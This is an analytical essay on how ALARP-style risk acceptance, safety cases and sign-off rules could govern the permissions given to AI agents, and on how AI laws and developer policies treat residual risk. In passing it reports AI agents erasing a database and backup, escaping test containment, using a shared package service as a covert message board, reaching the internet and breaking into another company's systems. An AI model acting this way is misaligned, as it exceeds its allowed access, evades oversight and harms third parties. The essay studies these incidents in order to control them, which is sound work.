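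British wildlife law shows what can happen when precaution has no proper standard of evidence. Developers must remove all reasonable scientific doubt about the effects on a protected site. Fingleton reports that the HS2 railway ended up with a £100 million tunnel to help shield about 300 bats, or more than £300,000 per bat. Offshore wind farms at Dogger Bank must compensate for 719 pairs of guillemots, at an estimated cost of £173 million, because birds from a colony 103 km away might look for food there. The official estimate of how far guillemots fly came from six tracked birds and included a 338 km flight in a year when their prey had collapsed. The government now plans guidance that excludes hypothetical or speculative risks.

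In 2002 a British interdepartmental group on risk assessment proposed a more workable test. It would reserve precaution for cases where evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis gives good reason to expect serious harm, and where the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. An agent that can erase a live database and its backup meets the first condition, because the agent at PocketOS did that. An agent that can order custom DNA from a laboratory without supervision arguably meets both. An agent that edits the company's holiday calendar meets neither, even if somebody can imagine a way it could lead to disaster.

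### Permissions that nobody may grant

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues for a fixed prohibition, the strictest form of precaution. The paper ranks systems by how much control people give up, from a model whose output doesn't affect the program's next step to an agent that writes and runs new code without human constraints. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people rise with each level and that nobody should build agents at the highest one. They prefer agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing different warning systems.

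A company can prohibit a capability without estimating its failure rate, which is a considerable advantage when the rate is so hard to measure. Engineers can't get around a prohibition by doubling their estimate of what a manual repair costs. A company can also prohibit a capability before anyone depends on it, although OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training only after an incident.

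Autonomy alone seems a poor basis for deciding whether to grant a capability, however. An agent that can run any code on a computer with no network connection can do little damage. Requiring approval for every write doesn't stop an agent from wiping a table if the engineer approves the command without reading it. Setting a threshold by the size of the harm is difficult too. Feakins and colleagues discuss a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when the harm reaches that level, and who would decide.

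Refusing a capability also carries risks. If the fire authority in Watt had banned unsecured loads, the woman would have had to wait under the lorry. Or suppose an agent protects a hospital's network and can disconnect an infected computer within a second, while the engineer on call takes twenty minutes. If the agent could not act without approval, attackers would have those twenty minutes to use the infected computer. HSE says a duty-holder should not introduce a safety measure that creates a different hazard if the new risk would still be greater than the old one when both are properly controlled. Its example of a measure that creates a different hazard is a scaffold fan, a platform that protects passers-by from falling objects but that scaffolders have to climb up to fit.

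Wrongly refusing a capability is usually easier to correct than wrongly granting one. A company that wrongly refuses an agent write access can grant it next year and will have lost only a year's savings, whereas a company that wrongly grants it may permanently lose records. This is a good reason to wait when delay does little harm, but a much weaker one in an emergency, when delay can also do permanent harm.

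Prohibiting a capability sacrifices the least when the agent can do nearly the same job without it. None of the repairs requires an agent that can erase the backups, so the company loses almost nothing by ruling that out permanently. The hospital could let its agent disconnect any computer that patients don't depend on, but never delete anything from a computer. If the alarm turned out to be false, an engineer could reconnect the computer in minutes. The hard cases are capabilities with great benefits, no safer substitute and a catastrophic worst outcome. A single company has no good claim to decide those cases, because most of the people who would bear the loss are not its customers.

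## Recording who accepts the remaining risk

Suppose the company grants part of the engineers' request and lets the agent write to selected live tables, with an engineer approving each write. Some customers will probably still lose records one day, and somebody has to accept that remaining risk on the company's behalf. The 1974 Act puts its duty on the employer, and ALARP doesn't settle which manager should sign off on it. The British armed forces and the US government both have procedures for this.

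### Who signs in British defence

Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) buys and maintains equipment for the Ministry of Defence. Under DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), nobody may operate equipment, which includes trialling or disposing of it, until someone has formally assessed its risks, justified them and declared them tolerable and ALARP. The leaflet is old, so current procedures may differ in detail.

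The person who accepts a risk to life is a duty-holder, which in defence means a named individual in the chain of command. A project leader can accept risks only within their delegated authority. They must refer the decision upwards if the remaining risk is unacceptable, or if only procedures or operating restrictions keep it tolerable. The second condition would apply to the database agent, because an engineer's approval is a procedure. The head of the engineering team therefore could not accept the risk of granting it write access.

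The evidence required depends on the risk. According to *Journey to ALARP*, a set of DE&S training slides, a short reasoned statement may be enough for a broadly acceptable risk. A tolerable risk needs evidence and an analysis of the options, which should include a formal cost-benefit analysis. The slides suggest disproportion factors from 1 for the lowest class of risk to 10 for the highest. DE&S also wants staff to record which measures they did not take and why.

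The acceptance has no standard expiry date, but the duty-holder must keep it under review. It can rely on a temporary control while engineers build a better one under a funded programme with deadlines. Missing those deadlines, particularly for lack of money, invalidates the ALARP status. If the military need that justified the risk changes, the duty-holder must validate it again. An activity may continue with a risk that isn't ALARP if stopping would endanger safety or national security more than continuing, but only while that remains true.

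### Who signs in US federal computing

US agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), under which a senior government employee, the "authorising official", takes responsibility for the risk of operating a computer system. Other staff can prepare the paperwork, but the official, who can't be a contractor, must make the decision and sign it.

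The official bases the decision on a plan describing the system's controls, an assessor's report on whether they work, and a list of known weaknesses with a date for fixing each. The authorisation may carry conditions. It traditionally lasted up to three years, though an agency that monitors a system closely enough can replace the fixed date with continuing review. A serious breach or a significant change to the system can end the authorisation sooner. A new official must review the evidence and either sign for the risk or reopen the decision. This rule would be useful for companies, where the manager who approved an agent may have changed jobs by the time it fails.

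The American official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and doesn't have to show that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. An official could therefore accept a risk that a cheap control would have removed. A company that wanted an ALARP record would also have to record which controls it rejected and why.

### The Nimrod safety case

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes how an RAF Nimrod caught fire on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday, but within minutes the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had met an exposed part of a very hot air duct, most likely after overflowing during the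 refuelling. That part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009, three years after the accident. He found that the design flaw was decades old and that the best chance of catching it had been the fleet's safety case, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The aircraft's manufacturers had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 for about £400,000.

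The Nimrod safety case left many hazards marked as unresolved, although people sometimes remember it as having recorded them as dealt with. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the one that destroyed XV230 was among them. The manufacturers nevertheless handed the safety case over as complete. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

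Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The people who flew and maintained it at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which according to the review should have served as a warning. Management also failed to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse earlier duct failures, according to *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the review on warnings about shrinking resources.

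A software company could make the same mistake much faster. A manager might see a form with nineteen entries completed and one marked "check whether the agent can reach the backups", and sign it because it looks nearly finished. The company could prevent this by forbidding sign-off while any open entry could lead to an intolerable loss. It should also be wary of the argument that the agent is safe because it has never destroyed anything. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean sessions are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 330 sessions.

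### What makes a record worth having

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long, hard to understand, and likely to give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. He pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier. In 2025 Fingleton's taskforce complained that nuclear safety cases, too, had become compliance paperwork.

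The complaint has persisted through at least two major inquiries, so bad habits are probably not the only cause. Whoever writes a safety case usually wants permission to go ahead, and a long document is harder to challenge than a short one. Consultants may also find it easier to justify a high fee with a long report.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and don't assume safety. He also recommended that they be short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who use the equipment. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

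Changing what the writer argues may help more than changing the title. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should identify where further work is needed. Kelly also warned that organisations often have someone who can write the argument but nobody who can challenge it. For an agent's permissions, an engineer from another team could do this by spending an hour looking for a way round the controls.

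Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk repeating the military's mistakes by writing safety cases at the end of development, mainly to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

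Greenblatt's worry is reasonable if people write the record after the decision. A company could check by counting how often a record has led someone to refuse a permission or add a control. If that has never happened in a hundred records, people are probably filling them in after the decision has been made.

### A record for the database agent

In the worked example, the company had to keep the agent out of the payment tables because doing so cost only 1.1 times the harm it prevented. The draft below therefore covers the other tables. It uses the same invented figures and assumes the agent is equally likely to fail in every session.

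| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability | Write to selected live customer tables, excluding payments. No access to backups. No right to pass the access on. |
| Model version | The exact version, settings, tools and instructions that the company tested |
| Purpose | Repair faulty customer records, in about 9,000 sessions a year |
| Controls | A trial on the copy, a snapshot before each change, and an engineer's approval of each write |
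| Options rejected, and why | Withholding this access would cost £198,000 a year and prevent £20,000 of harm. The ratio is 9.9, and the company chose a disproportion factor of 3 because it can compensate customers for these losses. |
| Residual risk | About one permanent loss of data in 11 years, or £20,000 of expected harm to customers a year |
| Evidence | 60,000 trials on the copy without a destructive write, and a test in which engineers caught 80% of planted faults |
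| Signatory | The director responsible for customer data, by name |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model changes, if that is sooner |
| Triggers for review | A destructive write reaches a live table, engineers catch fewer than 60% of planted faults, or someone gives the agent another tool |

Readers outside the team need the entry for rejected options most. It shows anyone who thinks that lost customer records deserve a factor of 10 that the decision depends on the choice of factor, so they can object.

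The 60% trigger comes from the same arithmetic. Without approval, the agent would cause an expected £100,000 of harm a year in these tables. If engineers caught only 34% of the destructive writes, £66,000 of harm would remain, and withholding access would cost exactly three times that. A trigger at 60% gives the company time to retrain the engineers or reduce the number of requests before it must withdraw the permission.

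The signatory shouldn't belong to the team that wants the agent, and must be able to pay for further controls. A manager with no budget can only accept the risk or stop the work, and will be under pressure to accept it. To avoid this, DE&S requires staff to refer the decision upwards if they can't control the risk within their resources.

### Hundreds of grants and short-lived models

A record like this is practical for one important permission, but engineers may give their agents hundreds of smaller ones a day. A manager who spent five minutes on each of 400 permissions would need more than 33 hours.

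The American framework allows one authorisation to cover many identical copies of a system. A company could similarly sign once for a class of grants, such as read access to product tables for up to an hour, and have its software log each grant under that class. A person would then sign only for a new class or an exception. The company would also need to cap the number of grants in each class, because the risk from one grant may be small while the combined risk from 400 a day is not. DE&S similarly wants the people who set risk limits for equipment to look at the combined risk, so that one project doesn't use up the whole allowance.

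If the developer replaces the model every few months, the company has to repeat its 60,000 trials each time or rely on evidence about a model it no longer uses. It is better to base the acceptance on controls that don't depend on the model, such as snapshots. In the earlier example, about 330 trials were enough when snapshots reliably restored nearly everything. The company should also ask the developer to keep the model version fixed, because an acceptance that expires when the model changes only works if the company knows about the change.

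An expiry date also affects the cost calculation. DE&S warns that repeatedly extending the life of equipment can invalidate an earlier cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a tool that delays every deletion by a day costs £60,000 to build and would prevent £10,000 of harm a year. If the company plans to use the agent for one year, the tool costs 6 times the harm it would prevent, so at a disproportion factor of 3 the company may refuse it. If the agent stays for five years, the ratio is 1.2 and the company should have built the tool at the start. Someone who renews the permission a year at a time, and counts only the next year's harm, could refuse the tool every year without noticing this.

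### Agents that pass on their access

A coding agent may divide its work among other agents and share its database password with them. The director signed to accept the risk of one agent, with a tested model and an engineer checking its writes. These other agents may run on a different model or read text from strangers, and nobody has accepted the risk of giving them the password.

The simplest rule is that an agent can't pass on access unless the acceptance record allows it. If it does, the second agent should get its own credentials, with no more rights than the first and no later expiry, and should be subject to every control on the first. Similarly, a project leader in British defence can't accept a risk beyond their authority. An agent could draft an acceptance record, but it shouldn't sign one, because it can't answer for the result or pay compensation.

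Agents can also share access without being formally granted it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a service for storing software packages as a message board by writing files to it. They also reached the internet through the service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. To catch this kind of sharing, the company would have to list everything that two agents can both write to, such as shared folders and logs, and treat each as a possible route between them, because a record of which agent holds which password would not have shown it.

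### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

OpenAI changed its procedures after the July incident and described them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A new model moves from research to use by employees, and then to release outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

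During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it thinks that training a model to behave well isn't yet enough to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, list what those teams found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI doesn't claim that its containment can't be breached.

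Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this, staff test how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. A public release requires more tests, including some by outside parties for the most capable models. OpenAI says that some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, did not yet meet its standards, so it delayed them.

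The procedure resembles risk acceptance in that a wider permission needs a new decision based on new evidence. The company with the database agent could do the same by requiring one signature for use on the copy, another for approved writes to live tables, and a third before allowing any write without approval. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

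It is less clear who accepts the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. "Leadership" is much vaguer than the named individual that British defence and US agencies require.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI doesn't yet describe its own documentation as full safety cases, and the paper treats safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation as a goal. Applying safety cases to training partly answers the criticism from Feakins and colleagues that developers write them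 too late.

Another September incident shows why a record should cover how quickly people can act on a trigger. An agent in training used a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the system itself fails, it stops the most capable research models, and any model that reaches the internet is paused automatically. The automatic pause may matter more than the 35-second halt because it doesn't wait for a person to act, and most of the September delay came after a person had begun checking.

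### People who bear the risk without signing

The customers in the database example have no say in accepting the risk, just as Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's evaluation and the crew of XV230 had none in the Nimrod safety case. The director's signature makes the director accountable, but it doesn't mean the customers have consented, and it shouldn't affect their right to compensation.

DE&S, like HSE, allows for this by setting stricter limits for the public. The company could also publish a summary of the record, giving the capability, the main harm and the expiry date, and invite objections before each renewal. Most customers would never read it, but a consumer group or a large business customer might. The company could fairly leave out details that could help an attacker, but not the fact that the agent can change customers' records.

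If outsiders can't influence the decision beforehand, they may have to rely on the courts. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. In such a case, a record of rejected controls could help the developer by showing that it considered a control carefully, or hurt it by showing that it knew about a cheap one and chose not to use it. Some companies may therefore prefer to write less down, but under the British burden of proof a company with no record would be in a weak position.

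### Removing a control

After a year without an accident, the engineers may ask the company to stop requiring their approval for every write. They could argue that approval takes more effort than it is worth, so ALARP no longer requires it. Safety engineers call it "reverse ALARP" when someone uses the test to justify removing an existing control.

The argument for removing a safeguard often counts costs that nobody can recover. Suppose a guard on a machine costs £50,000 to install and £500 a year to maintain, and prevents £1,000 of harm a year for ten years. Before installation, the ratio of cost to benefit is 55,000 ÷ 10,000, or 5.5, so the factory may refuse the guard if the limit is 3. After installation, keeping the guard costs only £5,000 over ten years and the ratio falls to 0.5, so the factory can't justify removing it on the grounds that it never had to buy it.

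HSE's rule that duty-holders may relax a control only if the risk remains ALARP seems a sensible compromise. If companies could never remove a control, they would be reluctant to try new ones and would have to keep old ones after the danger had gone.

Approval costs almost nothing to set up and a great deal to run, so the company could still avoid most of the cost by removing it. But for the tables that the agent may change, approval costs £27,000 a year and prevents £80,000 of harm, so the company clearly has to keep it. A year without an attempted destructive write doesn't change that, because at a rate of one in 20,000 sessions, the agent has a 64% chance of attempting none in 9,000 sessions.

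If a better model destroyed data only once in 200,000 sessions, approval would prevent £8,000 of harm a year and the ratio would be 3.4. The company could then drop approval at a factor of 3, but not at 10. By the rule of three, it would need about 600,000 trials without data loss to support the new rate.

Even then, the company should look for a cheaper form of approval before dropping it altogether. Suppose 5% of sessions include writes affecting more than 100 records, and these sessions account for 90% of the harm. Requiring approval only for them would cost £1,350 a year and prevent £7,200 of harm, so the company has to keep that part. Requiring approval for the rest would cost £25,650 and prevent £800 of harm. That cost is 32 times the benefit, so the company could drop this part even with a disproportion factor of 10.

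If the engineers instead argue that removing the approval step would add little risk because they approve everything without reading it, the company should still compare removal with approval that works, or with a substitute such as delayed deletion. Otherwise a team could get rid of any control by neglecting it until it stopped being useful.

Whoever removes the approval step is accepting a larger risk than the director signed for, so the old record no longer covers it. The company needs a new signature from someone with at least the director's authority. It should also keep the approval step ready to switch back on and decide in advance when to do so, such as when the model changes or when a destructive write first reaches a customer's record.

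## What AI laws and company safety policies already require

The director accepted the database agent's risk under the company's own rules. Legislators and AI developers have also set standards for how much risk may remain. Few of these standards weigh the cost of a control as ALARP does, and many apply to the model rather than to the tools it is given.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a few uses of AI, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help run a power grid. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's institutions disagreed about how far the provider must go. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the drafts,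 and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the final wording as amended to July 2026.

| Text | How far to reduce a risk | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | "as far as possible" | Risk that is "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | Risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final law | "in as far as technically feasible" | Risk "judged to be acceptable" |
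| ALARP | Until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate | Risk below the unacceptable band |

The final law dropped the word "reasonably" from the Parliament's version, along with the plan to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. But it kept a limit proposed by the Council, which represents the member states, so Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

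Whether a measure is technically feasible doesn't depend on its cost. In Marshall v Gotham, the House of Lords refused to read "reasonably practicable" as plain "practicable", and "technically feasible" is much closer to "practicable". Suppose Article 9 governed the database agent. Once the model had improved, having an engineer approve the agent's smaller writes cost 32 times the harm it prevented, so the company could drop that step under ALARP. But the step is clearly feasible, so on a literal reading of Article 9 the provider would have to build it in. The provider's best defence would be that nobody can "reasonably" mitigate a risk at that price.

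No court has ruled on that defence, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, thinks the Act already applies ALARP. On his reading, prohibited uses correspond to the unacceptable band, high-risk systems to the middle band and the rest to the broadly acceptable band. He concludes that providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The Act's categories roughly match the bands, but Article 9 contains no test of gross disproportion, and the source he cites at that point is a paper on investment risk. The Act also sorts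 systems by their use, before anyone has measured their risk, whereas HSE's bands apply to the risk itself.

Whether the Act covers an agent's permissions therefore depends on the agent's purpose. Repairing customer orders isn't a listed high-risk use, so Article 9 wouldn't apply to the database agent even if it could erase many tables. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally be high-risk. Its provider would have to consider what the agent may do without a recruiter's approval, because Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent for recruitment can itself become the provider.

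### The argument for ALARP in the Act

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote before the EU had settled the text of the AI Act, and they mainly criticized the phrase "as far as possible". A provider can always add one more safeguard to an AI system, so the phrase sets no point at which the provider can stop. They expected providers to stop anyway, partly because of cost, and to hide that cost was a reason.

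EU law required manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing those risks, treated the phrase as similar to ALARP and let manufacturers weigh costs, with a heavy bias towards safety. The European Commission objected in 2010. Under the European edition of the standard, manufacturers then had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

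The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. Certifiers now accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. In this field, "state of the art" seems to mean roughly current good practice.

EU medical device law defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, so manufacturers don't have to make an electrosurgical tool too weak to work. The Commission's AI proposal followed the wording of the device rules closely but left this definition out.

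If providers of AI systems also relied on the state of the art, whoever defines it would decide how much risk the public bears. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this would be either standards bodies, which consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, or large technology companies. They pointed out that Google had just announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, so that it wouldn't fall behind OpenAI.

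Their alternative comes from negligence law, where courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution and its effect on the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless.

They argue that this kind of weighing need not conflict with the EU's precautionary principle, because ALARP's gross-disproportion test favours safety over an even balance. They also think a disproportion factor that rises with the risk suits AI well, since AI's gravest harms are unlikely but extremely severe. They suggested ALARP as a "third way" if the institutions couldn't agree on either of the other wordings.

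The best reply is that a cost test lets a company put a price on harm to other people, and the company gains by setting it low. Suppose an agent that screens job applications wrongly rejects 200 qualified people a year because of their age, and correcting the fault would cost £300,000 a year. A company that values each rejection at £100 counts £20,000 of harm a year. The ratio of cost to benefit is 15, so the company could leave the fault alone even at a disproportion factor of 10. At £2,000 per rejection, the ratio would be 0.75 and the company would have to correct the fault.

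Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, and call the difficulty of such value judgements a strong objection. They respond that the people affected must have a say and that a regulator with political legitimacy must guide the judgement.

Under a rule of technical feasibility, a company must correct a fault if it can, whatever the cost. But harm can still be priced in the second half of the test, because someone, often the provider, must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An ALARP record would at least show the company's £100 figure, so a regulator could reject it. British employment tribunals generally award more than £1,000 for injury to feelings in discrimination cases, and those awards would be a better starting point.

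The reply therefore seems right about harms that have no independent valuation. Until a regulator sets a value for such a harm, a provider probably shouldn't be able to argue that preventing it costs too much. The reply is less convincing about deaths, injuries and stolen money, where outsiders can check the value used and ALARP gives the provider a clearer point at which to stop reducing risk.

### Laws on the most capable models

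Separate rules cover developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In the EU, a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how these developers can meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic risk", meaning risk on a very large scale. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung quote the Act's requirement that measures for such models be "proportionate to the risks". This wording sounds closer to ALARP than the wording of Article 9.

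However, the code lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. Those that sign it define risk tiers, mainly by a model's capabilities, and explain why their use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They must allow a safety margin, and may not go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable. The decision doesn't depend on comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit. Under the code, developers also consider which tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it, but only as influences on the model's systemic risk, so the code wouldn't help the company decide which customer tables to open to its agent.

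California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risk. The Act concerns catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no maximum probability for them, so a developer could in principle comply while accepting a high risk, as long as it disclosed this honestly in its framework.

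New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the original RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have read "unreasonable" much as courts do in negligence cases. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. It applies from January 2027.

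These laws mostly regulate models, not what each customer connects to them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one process for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. The process covers certain models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take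 against third parties.

This liability could affect permissions indirectly, because a developer that had to pay whenever an agent erased a stranger's records would have a reason to limit what customers let the agent do. But liability alone gives the developer reason to spend only as much on precautions as it expects to save in compensation, equivalent to a disproportion factor of 1.

### Where British safety law already applies

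The duty in the 1974 Act depends on whether people are in danger, so it can cover a permission granted to an AI agent even if the agent's model is small and ordinary.

The duty most clearly covers an agent that controls machinery, such as the factory press, but other agents can endanger people too. An agent that plans forklift routes in a warehouse might send a truck through a walkway at the end of a shift. A care home's agent could enter the wrong dose on a medication chart. HSE treats work-related stress as a health risk, so the duty would plausibly cover an agent that sets shifts and can leave staff without enough rest. In each case the employer would have to consider withholding the permission, narrowing it or adding a check.

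Regulations require operators of major chemical sites to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit the consequences for people and the environment. HSE regards this as equivalent to ALARP. The duty would therefore cover an agent that controls a valve there, even if the worst accident it could cause would poison a river without hurting anyone.

An agent that only leaks data or loses money falls outside the safety duty, though the boundary isn't perfectly sharp because some leaks can put people in danger. If an agent revealed the address of a women's refuge, a violent former partner might use it, and HSE expects duty-holders to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Leaking a list of ordinary customers' orders normally creates no such danger.

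The closest British rule for the customer database is Article 32 of the UK GDPR, which requires a company to give personal data a level of security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the "costs of implementation", among other things. The rule covers accidental loss and destruction as well as leaks, so it applies to the engineers' request. It lets the company consider cost but has no explicit bias towards safety. At a disproportion factor of 3, ALARP would require a control that cost twice the harm it prevented. Under Article 32, the company could more easily argue that the same control wasn't appropriate.

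### What the developers have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy on severe risks from their models. All three policies use capability thresholds and make some allowance for what other developers do. None contains a test like ALARP's gross disproportion test.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards that meet this standard during development. Before deployment, an internal group assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

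OpenAI's framework doesn't say how high the cost of reducing risk further must be before OpenAI can stop. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

ALARP would also require some safeguards that thresholds don't. If a model fell just short of High, and a filter costing £10,000 a year would prevent £50,000 of harm, the developer would have to install the filter under ALARP but not under the threshold.

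The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call their thresholds "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company makes it generally available only after an internal body has found the safety case adequate. The framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. It has no formula for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents.

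Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current in early December, keeps thresholds but separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

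In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI considered it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This assessment is more like the justification step in radiation protection than ALARP, because it weighs the whole activity instead of the next safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states several of its main claims about misaligned models in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Anyone using these claims in a gross-disproportion calculation would first have to choose numbers for those words.

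One of Anthropic's commitments depends on the cost of a particular safeguard. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that reduces risk significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower cost, the company promises a "significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release. Suppose the safeguard cost the competitor £1 million, and Anthropic would have to spend £5 million to prevent £10 million of harm. The commitment probably wouldn't apply, because Anthropic's cost would be five times the competitor's. ALARP would require the safeguard even at a disproportion factor of 1, whether or not a competitor had thought of it.

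Anthropic's policy addresses permissions in one threshold, which concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. A model can therefore cross the threshold partly because of the access people give it, and the recommended measures include restricting that access. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also adds controls, effective from 12 November, for customers who use Claude to take physical actions autonomously. These controls would affect the factory press but not the database.

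Even if industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. If a report relies heavily on this argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

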